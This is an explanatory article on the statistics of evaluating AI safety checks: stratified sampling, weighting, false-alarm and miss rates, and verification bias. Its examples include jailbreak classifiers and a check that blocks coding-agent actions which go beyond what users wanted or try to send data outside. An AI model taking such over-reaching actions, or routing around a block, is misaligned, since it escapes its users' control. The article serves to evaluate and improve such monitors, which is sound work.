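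Each case's weight is one divided by its sampling rate, and the same weights work for other measures. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital adds up the weights of the ambiguous questions that its check flagged and divides by the total weight of all ambiguous questions in the sample. The filter doesn't need to be accurate, because people supply the final labels, so a bad filter only makes the estimates less precise. But every question must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group left out of the sample.

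Very unequal weights make estimates from a sample less precise. In this example, the 10 unmarked questions carry almost a third of the total weight, so the estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on how the check handled them. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 87. The 410 ambiguous questions therefore estimate sensitivity about as precisely as 87 from a plain random sample would. That is still better than the 59 that 2,000 random questions would contain, and all 410 are useful for finding out what kinds of ambiguity the check misses.

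### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

When the hospital knows the share of each stratum exactly, the variance of the traffic average is

variance = sum over strata of (share² × success rate × (1 − success rate) ÷ cases in the stratum)

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. The table applies the formula to the Single-Turn check, using the four rates that Lee and colleagues published for SCARE and the hospital mix assumed earlier, in which 5% of questions are bad. All the figures are new calculations and assume independent cases.

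| How 4,200 cases are divided | Correct query | Wrong query | Ambiguous | Unanswerable | Standard error, traffic average | Margin, recall on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0.51 points | 2.8 points |
| In proportion to traffic | 2,889 | 1,101 | 105 | 105 | 0.46 points | 8.9 points |
| Neyman allocation | 1,639 | 2,179 | 193 | 189 | 0.39 points | 6.6 points |

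*Neyman allocation* minimises the standard error of the average for a given number of cases. It samples each stratum in proportion to its share of the population multiplied by √(success rate × (1 − success rate)). Single-Turn preserves 97.9% of correct queries, so testing another one adds little information. It fixes about half of the wrong ones, so those results are much harder to predict and more informative.

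For this check, the equal split loses very little precision on the traffic average and gains a lot on ambiguous questions. It estimates the overall success rate more precisely than a plain random sample of 4,200 queries, which has a standard error of 0.58 points, because the number of cases in each stratum of a random sample varies by chance. Klearman and colleagues split the total variance into variance within strata and variance between them. The variance between strata is 36% of the total for Single-Turn, and weighting by known shares removes it. A random sample can also reach about 0.46 points if the evaluator sorts the cases into strata afterwards and applies the known shares.

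The equal split reduces precision more for Two-Stage, which fails on a fifth of correct queries, the largest stratum in the assumed traffic. Its standard error is 0.93 points with equal strata and 0.65 with proportional ones, so a proportional test of about 2,100 cases would be as precise as the whole of SCARE. The Neyman allocation for Two-Stage also differs, with 2,723 correct queries instead of 1,639. Designers need a pilot study to estimate the success rates before they can use Neyman allocation, and no single allocation is optimal for every check a benchmark will be used to test.

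### Shares from one sample, success rates from another

A hospital rarely knows its shares exactly, but it can label a small random sample of its log to estimate them. It can then take the success rates from an *enriched* set, meaning one in which designers have deliberately raised the share of rare cases, such as SCARE. The uncertainty about the shares adds approximately this much to the variance:

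extra variance = sum over strata of (share × (success rate − traffic average)²) ÷ size of the random sample

The extra variance is large when the success rates are far apart, because moving a few cases from one stratum to another then changes the average a lot. If every stratum had the same success rate, the shares would not matter at all. For Single-Turn, with the SCARE results as the enriched set, the standard errors are

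| Random cases labelled | Error from the shares alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.60 points | 1.68 points |
| 500 | 1.01 points | 1.14 points |
| 2,000 | 0.51 points | 0.72 points |
| Shares known exactly | none | 0.51 points |

With 500 random cases, four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the shares, so enlarging the enriched set would barely reduce it. The enriched set is still worth having, because the standard error would rise to 1.68 points if the check were run on the 500 random cases alone.

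An error in the shares affects comparisons between checks less, because it shifts both checks' results in much the same way. With 500 random cases, uncertainty about the shares adds a standard error of only about 0.35 points to Single-Turn's 13-point lead over Two-Stage. Such errors affect precision more. If 25 of the 500 questions are bad, the true prevalence could plausibly be between 3.4% and 7.3%. The precision of a rejection would then be between 67% and 82% for Single-Turn and between 13% and 25% for Two-Stage, even if their sensitivity and false-positive rates were known exactly.

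Evaluators without access to any logs can try using public chat data instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those responses with the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. They were much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are mostly missing from WildChat.

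If a hospital took its 5% prevalence estimate from a source that could be off by a factor of three in either direction, Single-Turn's precision could be anywhere from 50% to 91%.

Williams and colleagues tried another way to get a realistic rate from an enriched set. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier GPT-5 models' results on hard prompts to the rates OpenAI later measured in use. They used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its results on the hard prompts. Their simulated traffic gave a better estimate than this method for six of nine kinds. A line fitted to so few models is unreliable, but the method needs no new traffic sample and could improve as more models are released.

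### Cases and controls from one population

Combining two samples works only if the ambiguous questions in the enriched set are about as hard as the hospital's own, and the previous section gave several reasons to doubt that. Medical researchers can avoid the problem with a *nested case-control* design. They first define one population, such as everyone who visited certain clinics with a given symptom, and sample both sick and healthy patients from it at known rates.

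Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested this design on 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound found a clot in 289 of them. The D-dimer blood test was abnormal in 271 of these 289 and in 621 of the other 1,006, so its precision was 30%.

The researchers then pretended to have fewer blood tests. They kept all 289 patients with a clot, drew 289 of the others at random, and repeated the draw 100 times. On average about 178 of the drawn patients had an abnormal result, which would suggest a precision of 60%. But each of them stood for 1,006 ÷ 289 = 3.48 patients, and with that weight the precision is

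271 ÷ (271 + 3.48 × 178) = 30%

The median over the 100 samples was also 30%. An ordinary case-control study can't make this correction, because nobody knows how large a population the healthy patients came from or what share of it the researchers recruited.

The medical design requires the true status of every patient and saves money by running the test under study on only some of them. Safety checks usually have the opposite costs, because running a check on a whole log is often cheap and finding out which outputs are bad is expensive. A nested design is useful once the labels exist. For instance, experts had already read the 1,161 peer reviews described earlier and found 20 with errors. To try a slow new detector, a researcher could run it on those 20 and on 200 of the clean reviews, counting each clean review 5.7 times. If there are no labels yet, it makes more sense to run the check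 first and use its decisions to choose which cases to label.

### False alarms counted on ordinary traffic

When bad cases are very rare, developers can measure sensitivity on an enriched set and the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Almost all ordinary traffic is good, so the share that a check flags is close to its false-positive rate. By the formula used earlier to estimate prevalence, the difference between the flagged share and the false-positive rate shrinks in proportion to the prevalence. If a check flags bad cases more often than good ones, the flagged share is an upper estimate of the false-positive rate, and it requires no labels. If people then read the flagged cases and remove the real failures, they get the false-positive rate almost exactly. Without that review, the flagged share is a good estimate only if bad cases are much rarer than flags. On the assumed hospital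 traffic, for example, Single-Turn rejects 3.9% of questions, although its false-positive rate is only 1.0%.

AI laboratories have published several figures of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a month from December 2025, the researchers ran the latest version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions but blocking nothing. It flagged 0.05% of queries. For the enriched sample, they paid people to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give forbidden help.

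| Version | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One check that reads both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheaper check first, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity first, then a stronger check | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

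The traffic figures are more precise than the attack figures. If the latest version were as vulnerable as the first, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious vulnerability. Because attackers adapt to the check and most attempts fail for other reasons, the number of vulnerabilities per attempt is not a miss rate and can't be used in the formula for precision.

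Anthropic describes the 0.05% in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The difference is probably tiny, since few people ask for help with such weapons. The comparison with the older system matters more. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first published system, but the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The 0.38% was also uncertain, because Anthropic had reported in 2025 that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

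In these results, the false-alarm rate was higher on public chats than in production. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs of the first two versions in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, those versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so the WildChat rate was 1.4 and 2.6 times the production rates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action, such as deleting files, without asking the user. Anthropic tested the check on three separate sets of cases.

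| Cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Together with the 0.4% false-positive rate, it gives a precision of 17% if one action in 1,000 is dangerous and 2% if one in 10,000 is. Low precision is tolerable for this system because a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic counts every blocked ordinary action as a false positive and doesn't describe checking whether any were dangerous, so 0.4% is an upper estimate. If the check catches 83% of dangerous actions, they can't be more than about 0.5%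 of the employees' actions, or it would have blocked more than 0.4%.

A low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic can hide a high rate for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its checks wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam set, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder, graduate-level questions. A company whose customers are mostly research chemists could therefore see far more false alarms than the overall rate suggests.

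OpenAI builds a set of hard test cases from real conversations. In its 2025 safety report for GPT-5, OpenAI described these "Production Benchmarks" as conversations representative of production data. It created them because its recent models were passing nearly all of its older test. In the later report for GPT-5.4, OpenAI described them as challenging examples built around cases that existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test made entirely of real conversations can therefore be a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use. To weight the results back to real traffic, a reader would need to know what share of conversations was hard enough to be included.

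### Failures among the cases that passed

It is tempting to label only the cases that a check flags, since there are few of them and somebody has to review them anyway. Those labels give the precision but say nothing about missed failures. Suppose a check flags 40 of 10,000 outputs and reviewers confirm that 25 are bad, a precision of 62.5%. The sensitivity depends on the 9,960 outputs that nobody read:

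| Bad outputs among those that passed | Failures missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20% |

To rule out the last row, somebody has to read a random sample of the passed outputs. A sample of *n* cases has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true failure rate is 3 ÷ *n*, a rule that Sheahan and Carroll apply to their 100,000 conversations. If a sample of 300 passed outputs contains no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1% and the sensitivity as low as 20%. Finding no failures in 3,000 would put the sensitivity at 71% or more.

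Developers can reduce this work by sampling some of the passed queries more heavily than others. In Cunningham and colleagues' latest system, the first stage sent about 550 of every 10,000 queries to the stronger check, which refused roughly 5 and passed the other 545. The first stage passed the remaining 9,450 itself. Missed attacks are probably more common among the 545, so reviewers could read a large share of those and a small random sample of the 9,450, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. If they skipped the 9,450, they would miss the attacks that fooled the first stage.

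Medical researchers call the error from selective labelling *verification bias*. Biesheuvel and colleagues point out that doctors in routine care order the definitive examination mainly for patients with suspicious earlier results. Their own data can illustrate the effect because every patient had the definitive examination, an ultrasound scan. Suppose doctors had scanned everyone with an abnormal blood test but only a random tenth of the others. Among the scanned patients, the blood test's sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of 94%, and its specificity 6% instead of 38%. Counting each scanned patient with a normal blood test ten times would correct both figures. In practice, doctors use judgment to choose whom to scan, so nobody knows the right weights.

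The 52 real actions in Anthropic's test of coding agents may have a similar bias. Each was either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. Users approve 93% of the requests they see, sometimes without paying much attention. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the check to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

Labels left over from ordinary work can be wrong as well as incomplete. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that reduces false alarms in a scanner for passwords and keys left in computer code. A developer may close an alert because the scanner was wrong, but also because they replaced the leaked password, accepted the risk, or wanted to get on with other work. Treating all closed alerts as false alarms in training or testing would teach the model to ignore real leaks. GitHub says important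 or ambiguous groups of cases may need review by hand, and recommends regularly sampling cases about which an automated judge is confident, since a systematic error there would otherwise go unnoticed.

*From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), a study of social media posts, separates these samples most clearly. It examined a dictionary that scores sentences for signs of grievance, such as threats or desperation, which analysts look for when assessing the risk of violence. An existing test set had 1,000 sentences that the dictionary scored highly and 1,000 labelled "random". All the "random" sentences scored close to zero, and 985 scored exactly zero. Because the dictionary could hardly distinguish among sentences with the same score, the way they were selected guaranteed a chance-level result on that half. Yet human annotators found at least slight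 signs of grievance in 228 of the "random" sentences.

Tian and Rizoiu built a new test set with three samples and assigned each one its own quantity:

- 1,500 sentences drawn at random, before they ran the dictionary, estimate how common grievance is and how well a detector works overall.
- 950 sentences with high dictionary scores show how often the dictionary is right when it signals grievance.
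- 950 sentences with scores near zero show how much it misses.

One language model that reads the whole post had an AUROC of 0.85 on the high-scoring sentences, 0.74 on the random ones and 0.64 on those with scores near zero. Tian and Rizoiu argue that a single figure for an arbitrary mixture of the high-scoring and low-scoring samples would describe no real population. They base claims about the population on the random sample, and say the other two samples could contribute only after reweighting.

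In the random sample, 12.9% of sentences expressed grievance. This figure depends on the mix of languages the researchers chose: 400 sentences each in English and Italian, 300 in French, and 200 each in German and Dutch. The rates for single languages, from 9.5% in Dutch to 15.5% in English, are easier to interpret. The labels also changed between the two test sets. In the old set, annotators found grievance in 23% of the low-scoring sentences and 46% of the high-scoring ones, and a population made up mostly of such sentences could hardly have a rate of 13%. The old annotators saw each sentence without the surrounding post, so they may have applied a looser standard. Sampling weights can't correct for a change in what counts as a bad case, so all the samples in a combined design need the same labelling rules.

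### What a test report should contain

Readers can adapt a test to their own traffic if the report gives enough detail. For Single-Turn on SCARE, a short version could look like this:

| Item | Single-Turn with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|
| Correct queries preserved | 97.9% (95% interval 96.8–98.6%) |
| Wrong queries corrected | 49.6% (46.6–52.6%) |
| Ambiguous questions recognised | 31.6% (28.9–34.5%) |
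| Unanswerable questions recognised | 70.7% (67.9–73.4%) |
| Precision of a rejection | 37%, 75% and 94% if 1%, 5% and 20% of questions are bad |
| Good cases | Sound questions; the precision assumes that 72.4% have a correct query |
| Origin of the cases | Queries from seven text-to-SQL systems; many of the bad questions written by GPT-4o |
| Passing every query unchanged | 25% handled correctly on SCARE, against 62.5% for the check; 68.8% against 82.9% on the assumed traffic |

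The intervals treat the cases as independent, which is too optimistic because SCARE reuses some questions across cases. Tian and Rizoiu handle a similar problem by resampling whole posts instead of single sentences when they calculate intervals. Designers of a benchmark like SCARE could resample questions together with all their candidate queries.

Calculating precision at several prevalences is more useful than guessing one. Abbasi and colleagues calculate it for attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and they set each detector's cut-off without looking at the test data. A report also needs to describe the harmless cases, because precision in Abbasi and colleagues' tests depended heavily on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious.

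A description of the cases' origin should state who or what produced them, how the designers selected them, and the sampling rate if they came from a log. For rare failures, it should also state how many ordinary cases the designers examined. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), for example, reports that its simulated traffic can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

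Comparing a safety check with a baseline that passes everything keeps a check that blocks nothing from being mistaken for a safe one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a test in which two text-only guards received harmful and harmless requests as images. They blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, the 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, or the 100 ordinary requests. Their false-positive rate was 0% only because they could not read the images. When given the same requests as text, both guards blocked harmful requests far more often than ordinary ones.

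A check sometimes replaces manual review rather than a practice of passing everything. Anthropic calls a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who let their agents act without any approval, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the check did at least as well as the average user's manual approvals on every measure, based partly on a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers.
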